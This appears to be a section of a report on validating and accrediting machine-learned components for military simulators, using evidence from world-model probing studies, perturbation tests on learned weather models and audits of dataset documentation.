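Linear probes can mislead because they can detect information that a model may not use. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six networks with random, untrained weights passed a threshold that its researchers had previously used as a sign of learned physics. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the answer is coded. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear probe on an Othello network identified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with about 99 percent accuracy. With "black", "white"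 and "empty", accuracy was only about 75 percent, no better than one could do by knowing where players had placed discs and ignoring the flips.

So an Othello network can contain an almost complete representation of the board and still not rely on it when learning a new task. The same may be true of force in the orbit network. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) still cites the orbit experiment as showing that such networks consistently fail to internalize Newtonian mechanics. That claim is too strong given the work of Internò's team. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the network contained an approximation of the force but didn't apply Newton's law when Vafa and colleagues retrained it. Whether the network applies the law matters more for a simulator, because the outputs depend on what the network uses.

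### Training conditions that produce Newtonian structure

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accepted that the orbit network had failed and looked for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's codes reproduced the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Without an accurate representation of position, the network could hardly calculate distances or their inverse squares.

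They then trained new transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed star of constant mass, and made three changes. The networks received coordinates as continuous numbers. Noise added to the past positions during training taught them to recover from their own errors. The researchers also varied how many past positions a network could use, which made the biggest difference to what it learned:

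| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When the network had a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. When it had only two positions, it computed the force, as in Newtonian mechanics.

A little algebra shows why. For a short time step Δt,

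next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that receives the current and previous positions lacks only the acceleration, which depends on the force, and it must compute that acceleration to predict well. The limit of two positions is also an assumption taken from Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's present position and velocity determine its future. A reviewer could judge that assumption before training began. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who knows the general form of a law can get a network to learn the rest, much as Göring and colleagues found with their list of candidate terms. It gives less reason to expect a network to find the form unaided.

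The network with the long history also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. An official choosing between the two by comparing their outputs would have picked the network that represented the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculated that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

Other researchers changed the inputs or the training objective. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a model that received velocities as well as positions recovered Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and its frequency. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, compared with the exact value of −1.5. The relation describes orbits but does not give the force that causes them. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer that was trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring, and internally computes the matrix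 exponential, a standard way to solve such problems. Ordinary training can therefore be enough for simple systems.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argued that transformers often miss the underlying state because they can look up any earlier part of a sequence, so they don't need to summarize it. They trained the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item, and proved that a network that did both perfectly would summarize everything in the past that is relevant to the future. Real networks only approximate this, although the method improved results on several benchmarks. The proof doesn't guarantee that a person could read the summary.

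*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that small design choices matter. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells that all change according to one fixed rule. Each rule in this study was an 18-row table that gave a cell's next color based on its current color and its number of black neighbors. Networks received eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight, a total of 512 cells.

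A standard image-processing network got 96.3 percent of the cells right but completed only 18.9 percent of the runs without an error. Guo and Liu then changed the design so that the network processed adjacent frames together, pairing each situation with its outcome, and it completed 99.7 percent of the runs without an error. The original network had access to the same information, and five times as much training did not help it.

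In a harder version, the observed frames left out some situations whose outcomes the network had to predict. Those outcomes followed from a regularity shared by the whole family of rules. The standard network completed 10 percent of these runs and the redesigned one 98.8 percent. Networks can therefore fill a gap in the data correctly, but these had learned from many other rules with the same regularity, and a developer with logs from a single enemy radar has no such family to train on.

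### What an official can test without the weights

An accrediting official often receives a learned component as a finished program that accepts inputs and returns outputs. The official can run some of these tests with only that program.

| Test | Access required | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme condition, sensitivity | Ability to set inputs and run the component | Parameters that are not inputs |
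| Modified behavior | The same, plus knowledge of how the altered real system behaves | A separate part to alter or switch off |
| Long runs and spread of outputs | Ability to run the component many times | A trusted standard for comparison |
| Inductive bias probe | Ability to fine-tune copies, directly or through the supplier | A theory that specifies the state |
| Linear probe | The network's internal values | The same theory, and proof that the network uses what the probe finds |

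The radar network discussed earlier was trained on aircraft with cross-sections between 10 and 40 square meters. If it had learned a straight line through the two ends of its data, an official could expose the fault with an extreme-condition test by setting the cross-section to zero. A target that reflects nothing produces no echo, but the line would still predict detection at about 153 km. The test doesn't require a stealthy aircraft or an inspection of the network's weights.

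A sensitivity test would also work if it included cross-sections beyond those in the logs. Under the fourth-root law, raising the cross-section 16-fold, from 2.5 to 40 square meters, should double the range, but the line gives an increase of only 58 percent. Between 10 and 40 square meters, the line gives the correct increase, so an official who tested only inside the training domain would find nothing wrong.

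In the radar equation, doubling the transmitter's power increases the range by about 19 percent. The official can't test whether the network reproduces this effect if all the logs came from one type of radar, because power never varied and is probably not an input. The same goes for wavelength, antenna gain and the detection threshold. An analyst therefore can't use the network to study an improved enemy radar, and the accreditation should state this limit.

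Barlas's epidemic is a severe example of this problem. A network trained on the monthly number of visible cases would take past case counts as its input and have no setting for recovery time, length of immunity or fertility, the parameters that Barlas varied. A tester could only test it with invented, unusual histories, such as a long run of zeros, after which the count should stay at zero.

A contract could require the developer to make such parameters inputs and to vary them deliberately in the training data. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) suggests that this helps. The study fitted models of a material under load to simulated tests in different climates. Models fitted to passively observed data had an average error of 3.6 percent in a hot, dry climate like those in the data, but 16.9 percent in a hot,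 humid one, where the worst error was 41.5 percent. Models fitted to data from deliberate interventions stayed within 3.2 percent in both climates. Like other interventions, varying the parameters deliberately is practical for an emulator but not for a component fitted to logs of an enemy's radar.

Officials can also learn more from the outputs. Scoring whole runs is much stricter than scoring single predictions. If a network got 99.9 percent of cells right and its errors were independent, about 40 percent of Guo and Liu's 512-cell runs would still contain at least one error. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) describes networks whose generated motions each looked plausible, although the spread of a physical quantity such as energy across many motions was wrong. An expert who watched simulated flights one at a time could easily miss this, but a tester could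 find it by generating a thousand flights and comparing the spread of their speeds or fuel consumption with a trusted standard.

An official usually can't run the inductive bias probe without the supplier's help, because it involves retraining copies of the network. For language models, prompting can serve as a rough substitute. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a prompt listing a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the other values. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and most of the answers were poor. Those models are now well behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do, but an official could repeat the procedure on any model that accepts a prompt.

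## Perturbation tests on learned weather models

Weather models are the most thoroughly tested learned simulators. Weather services now use them routinely, although most contain no written equations for the motion of air. Since 2023, researchers have perturbed these models in many ways to find out what physics their weights imply. These tests follow the same logic as Barlas's structure-oriented behavior tests, but the system being modeled, the atmosphere, is real and has a well-developed theory.

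### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. A learned model usually replaces all of this with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the common design as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where x is the state of the whole atmosphere, NN the network and Δt usually 6 to 24 hours. A network with a 24-hour step takes today's weather and returns tomorrow's. Feeding tomorrow's weather back in gives the day after.

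The training examples come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Most developers use about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Because the physics-based model filled the gaps between observations, the network is partly fitted to measurements and partly an emulator of that model.

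Several of the tests used Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. It represents five quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and four more at the surface. Its four separately trained networks forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Errors build up with every step, so the model combines these networks to use as few steps as possible. For example, a 32-hour forecast uses the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice.

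### Disturbances with known outcomes

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather four classic problems whose outcomes meteorologists already knew. They started from average winter or summer conditions, x̄, which are smoother than any single day in the training data. The network would normally drift away from this average, so they subtracted the drift at each step:

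x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is the network and f is an optional steady influence, such as heating. If nothing disturbs the atmosphere, the equation returns x̄ forever, so any change must come from the disturbance.

| Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 °C per day near the equator | A chain of high- and low-pressure areas spread toward higher latitudes and strengthened over 20 days |
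| A trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific in winter | A storm formed at the surface within two days, and smaller ones followed upstream |
| Low pressure at one level only, with no matching wind | Air flowed toward the low, then turned until it circled the low |
| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic in summer | Lows deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes and shallower ones did not |

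The third experiment tests geostrophic adjustment. Air starts to flow toward low pressure, but the Earth's rotation deflects it, to the right in the northern hemisphere, until it blows along the lines of equal pressure. In Pangu-Weather, the wind reached about 5 meters per second after one hour and 10 after three, turning clockwise as it strengthened. After six hours it was nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. A Foucault pendulum at the same latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn, so the timing is plausible. When Hakim and Masanam moved the low to the equator, where the deflection is weakest, the wind turned more slowly.

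They also repeated the hurricane experiment with all water vapor removed, and the storm quickly decayed. This is an extreme-condition test, because condensing vapor supplies a hurricane's energy. Pangu-Weather has no formula for condensation, so it must have learned the connection from the data.

Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents it. It didn't, which is good evidence that the network learned something about how signals travel. But they judged the results mainly by their resemblance to published patterns, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The training data also contained many real hurricanes, so the fourth experiment provides little evidence about storms stronger than any in the data.

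### Very small errors

In the same year, Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found a disturbance that Pangu-Weather handles badly. They ran sets of five forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and measured how fast the forecasts drifted apart. As a reference they used ICON, a German physics-based model. Their measure was difference kinetic energy,

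DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the two horizontal components of the wind at high altitude and var is the variance across the five forecasts. In one test, the starting differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In the other, they were 1,000 times smaller.

When the initial differences were of realistic size, the two models broadly agreed. After three days, Pangu-Weather's DKE was about half of ICON's, and the forecasts diverged in similar places. When the initial differences were tiny, ICON's forecasts diverged extremely fast in the first few hours, because small errors multiply in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Pangu-Weather's DKE only tripled in three days and was then about 100,000 times too small. If errors really grew that slowly,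 better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

Comparing outputs would have missed the problem, because the typical wind error at three days was between 4.6 and 4.9 meters per second in every experiment with either model.

Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) tested six learned models against six criteria, including whether early errors grow mainly where it rains. None met all six. ICON qualitatively reproduced the butterfly effect even on a grid so coarse that its output was about as smooth as that of the learned models.

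Some of the learned models showed fast early perturbation growth, but it came from numerical noise, probably caused mostly by low-precision arithmetic on graphics processors. The fast growth disappeared entirely in two models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors. A tester who measured only the growth rate might have approved them. Accreditation of such a model should therefore cover the hardware as well as the software.

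NeuralGCM's failure also matters for hybrid designs. The model solves the equations for large-scale air motion in conventional code and uses a network only for processes such as cloud formation. The butterfly effect starts in those processes, so solving the large-scale equations correctly did not prevent the failure. The hybrid radar model suggested earlier could have the same weakness in its learned correction.

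Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and objective on data from a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and varied how much detail the data included. Networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks that received complete data had errors that grew much as they do in the simplified system itself, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

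Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The 24-hour network makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the butterfly effect. The 1-hour network, run by itself, shows something like it but makes useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. As with the orbit networks of Liu and colleagues, choosing a network by forecast accuracy would favor the less physical one.

They also devised a new test by training networks to run the weather backward. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and conventional equations break down when a computer runs them in reverse. A learned model still produced useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forecast model was useful up to 9.1 days ahead.

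Barlas could find the cause of a failed test by reading a formula. For the learned weather models, this explanation came three years after the first failure, and finding it required training a dozen new networks.

### Consistency in ordinary forecasts

A tester can also check whether the variables in a normal forecast are consistent with each other. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, ran this check on Pangu-Weather at ECMWF, comparing its forecasts with ERA5 and with the IFS, ECMWF's own physics-based model.

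Real winds depart slightly from geostrophic balance, and these departures are connected with rising air and rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the departures faded faster than the balanced part of the wind. Bonavita calculated vertical air speeds from the horizontal winds and found them about 40 percent lower than in a physics-based forecast with the same nominal resolution. The departures that produce much of the weather were therefore too weak, even though the model correctly turned the wind toward balance in Hakim and Masanam's experiment, which looked at the direction of the response rather than its size.

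Pangu-Weather's forecasts were also blurred, with too little energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 km. It underestimated the strength of Typhoon Doksuri in a forecast more than five days ahead, giving a minimum pressure of 986 hPa when the actual minimum was 944 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The IFS forecast 957 hPa.

Blurring can improve a model's score. If a forecast puts a sharp storm slightly in the wrong place, an average-error score penalizes it twice, once for the missing storm and once for the false one. A smooth forecast avoids much of that penalty. Bonavita suspected that this explained part of Pangu-Weather's accuracy and concluded that the model was not a general-purpose simulator of the atmosphere. Some of Bonavita's averages came from only a few days in September 2023, but the blurring also appeared in Selz and Craig's work.

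Newer models have reduced the problem. GenCast, which generates a range of possible forecasts, keeps energy realistic down to scales of about 300 km, but it still failed the butterfly test.

### Storms withheld from training

The most direct test of extrapolation is to remove extreme events from a model's training data and then check whether it can forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

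The team trained one version on all the data. For a second, they removed every moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data, so for a third version they removed the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. For two more versions, they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested the resulting 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

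The version trained on all the data and the one trained with random data removed both forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Nothing in its forecasts showed that they were wrong, so a forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate storm instead of a devastating one.

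Yet all three versions scored about the same on global weather and on weaker storms, so an official who saw only those scores would have had no reason to prefer one. This is strong evidence against assuming that a learned component can extrapolate from mild cases to severe ones. The operational testing manual allows that assumption only when it is based on physical law or similarly well-established knowledge.

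A check of physical consistency would also have failed to distinguish the two versions of FourCastNet, one trained with strong storms and one without. In a mature tropical storm, the inward pressure force balances the outward Coriolis and centrifugal forces. Both versions' forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the center, and the version that forecast the storms well was no more consistent than the one that failed.

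Networks trained without the strong storms of only one ocean did better. They could still predict some intense storms there, apparently by learning from the other ocean. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a similar case from later work by Sun's team. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The models had probably learned from comparable events elsewhere.

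This makes the training domain harder to define than in the radar example. Dubai's past rainfall would have suggested that the 2024 event lay outside the domain, but the forecasts succeeded. Pressures below 988 hPa were common in the training data for FourCastNet's failed version, because winter storms outside the tropics also reach them. A check of the pressure range would therefore have placed Category 5 storms inside the domain, but winter storms work differently from hurricanes, and training on them didn't help. A reviewer needs to know which past events involve the same physical process, and the range of each variable doesn't show that.

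More recent evidence on extremes is mixed but increasingly favorable to learned models. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models did better than learned ones on record-breaking weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that learned models that forecast a range of outcomes missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based system. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three such models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use had a larger advantage over the physics-based system near cyclones than globally. Claims that learned models are generally poor at extremes are therefore out of date. But these studies evaluated existing models and did not withhold storms from training, so they don't overturn the result of Sun's team. A local record may also resemble events elsewhere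 in the training data, as Dubai's rain did.

### Which tests are enough

A model that passes one test may fail another, even when both concern the same physics. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four learned models perfect values for one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. It tested whether these values would correct each model's other variables, as they would under real weather physics. The four behaved very differently. Two general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long thought this mostly failed. Yet Aurora is also one of the models that showed no butterfly effect.

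Which of these results matters depends on the intended use. If a government wants to know where to place a new weather satellite, the correction test is directly relevant, because a satellite's value depends partly on how its measurements improve the rest of the forecast. If the government wants to know how much further ahead forecasts could reach with near-perfect measurements, the butterfly test is decisive, and Aurora would give the wrong answer. For a forecast of next week's weather, neither test may be needed. Selz and Craig saw no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms such forecasts on average, because present measurement errors are far larger than those in their test.

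Testers can therefore start by listing what users will change and by how much, and then choose disturbances of the same kind and size. This is hard to do without a theory of what matters. Meteorologists knew to remove water vapor or shrink the starting errors because they had a written theory in which both matter, but testers of a learned enemy commander may have no such theory.

The weather tests also relied on trusted simulations. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change, so the evidence for the butterfly effect at this scale comes from theory and from models such as ICON. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cautioned that disagreement with a conventional model does not by itself prove a learned one wrong. That is reasonable, but a tester without a conventional model can't discover the disagreement.

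*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used an algorithm to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would turn it into a storm resembling Hurricane Sandy. The resulting storm followed a path similar to Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. A tester could search a combat simulator for extreme outcomes in the same way. But the search, like an agent trained by reward, may exploit a fault in the simulator instead of finding a real danger. The tester would have to repeat the case in a trusted model to tell which had happened.

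Researchers have begun assembling such checks into standard sets, including *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) for physical consistency and *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) for the structure of extreme events. Standard sets make models easier to compare, but they can't replace tests chosen for a particular use, and developers may learn to satisfy them without improving anything else.

### Why weather centers could adopt them anyway

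In August 2023, ECMWF began running several outside learned models daily and publishing their charts. It put its own model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 alongside the physics-based IFS. According to *Data driven climate modelling*, an article from FERS, which organizes courses in the field, ECMWF had a team of 50 working on AIFS, and the US weather agency NOAA has released a set of AI-driven models. *AICON* (2026) describes another operational model, from the German Weather Service.

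The published case for learned models rested mainly on comparing their output with the weather that followed, using average errors, correlations and storm tracks. Hakim and Masanam, Selz and Craig, and Bonavita had all published their first tests by the end of 2023, so the known failures evidently did not prevent adoption. Bonavita, who worked at ECMWF, concluded that learned models could usefully add to conventional forecasts even though they were not faithful simulators.

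Comparing outputs requires care even here. Bonavita pointed out that developers often started Pangu-Weather from ERA5 and the IFS from its operational analysis. ERA5 uses observations from up to six hours later, which gave the learned model an advantage of about six hours. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) concluded that forecasters could use the learned models' storm tracks directly, but that their intensity forecasts needed correction first. Trusting some outputs more than others in this way resembles limited accreditation in VV&A.

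Weather centers can take this approach because they keep receiving new observations to test against. A center that issues two ten-day forecasts a day can score 730 a year against worldwide observations, none of which existed when the network was trained. If a new version is worse in common conditions, the center will soon find out. Each forecast also starts from fresh observations, so errors have only days to build up. The physics-based model remains available for comparison, and learned models depend on such models for their training data and starting conditions.

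Even this supply includes few of the most dangerous events, since six years produced only 20 storms that met Sun's definition of Category 5. Developers of combat simulators have far less data. A program might fly a few dozen test sorties against a stand-in for an enemy radar, and years may pass before anyone observes the real one in use. A simulated battle also runs without new observations to correct it, so an early mistake by a learned model of an enemy pilot can affect the rest of the battle.

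## Audits of data documentation

Developers of combat simulators usually can't check a learned model against new observations every day, as weather centers can, so they need to know exactly what their existing data cover. Good data documentation would show this, and it might also provide some of the information a reviewer looks for in a conceptual model.

### What a data record contains

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version for datasets has over fifty questions, by the count in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), and covers motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

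The answers to several of these questions would expose weaknesses in the radar logs discussed earlier. When asked whether the dataset contains every possible case or only a sample, the developer would have to admit that the logs contain only successful detections. The answer about instruments would reveal that all the logs came from one type of radar. Under preprocessing, the developer would have to mention any entries deleted as clutter, some of which may have been real but faint echoes. An honest list of tasks for which nobody should use the dataset would include those involving small targets and low-flying aircraft over water.

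Gebru and colleagues want creators to read a datasheet's questions before they collect any data. A team that realizes it has planned no flights over water can then add some, much as a reviewer of a conceptual model can catch a wrong assumption before anyone writes code. But Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. Nobody has to test the creator's written answers, whereas international standards specify how to test a capacitor described in an electronics datasheet.

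Filling in a full datasheet takes time, and most later formats are shorter or more specialized. Data cards cover provenance, collection, representativeness and ethics, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). Dataset nutrition labels give statistics, including how often particular values occur together. Croissant, a machine-readable format, has 30 fields in version 1.1. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made part of Croissant compulsory for new datasets in 2026. A draft standard from September 2025, used as a reference in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026), has separate templates for datasets and models.

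For US military simulators, the nearest equivalent is a set of data quality templates in the Recommended Practices Guide. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 requires developers to follow these templates when they list data sources, dates and metadata. The instruction defines data quality as the correctness, timeliness, accuracy, completeness, relevance and accessibility that make data fit for use. These six properties describe only the data, so a network trained on a dataset that has all of them could still learn the wrong law.

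### Field by field

The table compares the main contents of a conceptual model with the closest entries in a data record, using the radar example.

| Conceptual model | Closest entry in a data record | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Entities: radar, target, signal path | What each log entry represents and which variables it contains | Whether the network represents them separately |
| Sources: physical laws, measurements | Who collected the logs, when and with which radar | A reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere |
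| Omitted factors: jamming, rain | Missing values, sampling, known limitations | Factors that nobody recorded or thought of |
| Range of validity | Conditions covered, uses to avoid | How the outputs go wrong outside that range |
| Simplifications: fixed cross-section | Preprocessing, such as averaging over angles | Simplifications introduced by training |
| Algorithms and causal relationships: the fourth-root law | None | The whole entry |

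A datasheet does have a question about relationships, but it means links between records, such as which echoes came from the same aircraft.

Omitted factors are also harder to handle in data than the table suggests. A modeler who leaves rain out of the radar equation has decided to model dry weather, but logs with no column for rain may still cover rainy days, in which case the network's predictions mix wet and dry conditions in unknown proportions.

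Developers can fill some of these gaps by writing down their own choices. Model cards have space for the training algorithm, parameters and features, as *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) shows. Several such choices contain assumptions that a physicist could dispute:

- **Inputs.** Leaving out the sea surface assumes that it doesn't matter or never changes.
- **Objective.** Suppose a radar detects an aircraft at 200 km in dry weather and 100 km in heavy rain, half the logs come from each, and weather is not an input. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 150 km, which is wrong in both kinds of weather.
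- **Preprocessing.** If the developer takes logarithms of both range and cross-section, the fourth-root law becomes log R = log K + ¼ log σ, which is a straight line. Even a simple linear fit to the large aircraft would then give the correct 32 km for the stealthy target.
- **Symmetries.** A developer can force a network to respond in a fixed way when an input changes. Suppose the rule is that multiplying the cross-section by any number a multiplies the range by a^(1/4). Setting a = 1/σ gives R(σ) = R(1) × σ^(1/4), so the data only have to determine the constant R(1), which is K.

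The symmetry rule restates the radar equation's law, and a reviewer could accept or reject it before training. The more a developer builds into the network, the closer its description comes to a conceptual model. A general-purpose network with standard settings gives a reviewer much less to judge. Developers also tend to document the less useful details. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a sample of 100 model cards and found that over 90 percent gave the architecture, but only about 60 percent mentioned uses to avoid.

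### How complete the records are

Published audits mostly cover public datasets of text and images, so they are only a rough guide to what a defense contractor would deliver. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, as they stood in March 2023. Only 30.9 percent had a dataset card with anything in it, although these accounted for 95 percent of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 percent had cards with all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent of those with no downloads. The study's software only checked whether each heading had text under it, so a card counted as complete could still be nearly useless.

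Researchers hand-coded 321 cards for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), and the results show which parts people skip:

| Section of the card | Cards with full or partial content | What it would tell a reviewer of radar logs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | 68% | What the logs are for |
| Dataset structure | 67% | Which variables each entry contains |
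| Additional information | 46% | Who compiled the logs, and the license |
| Dataset creation | 17% | Where the logs came from and why someone collected them |
| Considerations for use | 9% | Known gaps and biases |

The last two sections would do the most to replace a conceptual model, and they are the ones that developers most often leave empty.

Larger and newer surveys checked for simpler information and still found little of it. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 12.9 percent of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets had a task label and 10.2 percent had a language label. The site has since grown to over 900,000 datasets, and *AtlasNLP* (2026) reports that such labels are missing from at least 80 percent of records. Links from models to their data were rarer still in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), where only 7.1 percent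 of 1.9 million models declared any training dataset. The figure was 39 percent for the roughly 98,000 automatically generated inventories in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which probably counted a different selection of models and a broader range of information.

Many of these repositories are experiments that nobody expected others to use. Datasets with a published paper are a fairer test. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz et al., 2026) checked 602 such papers against the 30 Croissant fields and found that they covered 19.2 on average. Over 90 percent of the papers discussed limitations, a far higher share than for the dataset cards, but fewer than a quarter said when the data were collected or what was missing from them. Papers on robotics datasets, arguably the closest to military simulation, covered the fewest fields, with an average of 17.7. A language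 model labeled 500 of the papers without human review. The 102 papers checked by people averaged 21.7 fields, so the overall average may be slightly too low, or those papers may document their data better.

People also disagreed about what some of the papers' entries should say. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.96 on whether a dataset receives live updates but only 0.46 on how its creators preprocessed it. Preprocessing can determine how a model extrapolates, as the logarithm example shows, so a vague description of it is a serious gap. Arda's team built a tool that drafts records from papers, which would save time. But Gebru and colleagues did not want automatic datasheets, because they wanted creators to think about the questions.

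### Records that are filled in but wrong

A complete record can still be inaccurate. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections back to their creators and compared the creators' licenses with those listed on hosting sites. The sites gave no license for more than 70 percent of the datasets. When Hugging Face listed a license that the team could analyze, its category of permitted use differed from that of the creator's license 66 percent of the time, and was often more permissive.

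A license is one of the few entries that outsiders can check against an original. If people copy even licenses incorrectly, readers have reason to be at least as suspicious of statements about sampling or bias, although a license itself contains no information about physics. The audit also gives some reason for optimism, because the team reduced the share of unspecified licenses to 30 percent by looking for the missing information, much of which already existed.

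An accurate record can also be too general. *XTREMESPEECH* is a dataset of online speech from four countries, and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls its documentation otherwise exemplary. But the labels in the Kenyan part had a reliability score of only 0.13, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A single datasheet for logs from four radars could likewise fail to show that one radar was badly calibrated.

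For these reasons, an official should ask for the data as well as its documentation. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, recommended datasheets and treated undocumented data as a sign of high risk. It also rated what assessors need in order to judge a component's performance. It rated the training data "critical" and documentation "medium", which means assessors can manage without documentation.

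### One record, two networks

The two radar networks described earlier disagree about the stealthy target, but even a perfect data record would fit both, so a reviewer with only that record must accept both or reject both. Adding the architecture and objective to the record doesn't help if the networks differ only in their random seed. A record that also included the seed, code and hardware might identify a single network, but the reviewer would have to repeat the training to find out what that network predicts.

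Missing conditions are much easier to find from the record. A reviewer who knows radar can list the conditions that matter, then look for each one there. Missing combinations of conditions are harder to find, because most records give a range for each variable separately, which makes the coverage look far better than it is. If ten variables each have a low, middle and high band, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and 10,000 log entries can cover at most 17 percent of them.

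### Measuring distance from the training data

Software can check for unusual combinations while a simulator runs. A common method is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average of the training data and allows for variables that tend to rise and fall together. For two variables it is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²),

where a and b are the number of standard deviations by which each variable exceeds its average, and ρ is the correlation between them.

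Suppose the large aircraft in the logs usually flew high, giving size and altitude a correlation of 0.95. A bomber 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the mean. If the same bomber flies 1.5 standard deviations below the average altitude, the distance rises to 9.5. Both cases would pass a separate check of each variable's range, but the second combination hardly appears in the network's training data.

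Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training example, or compare cases by the values they produce inside the network. Comparing internal values can be misleading, because a network that ignores altitude may produce the same values for high and low bombers. Smith and colleagues point out that models can be extremely confident and still wrong, so the network's confidence is no substitute for these methods.

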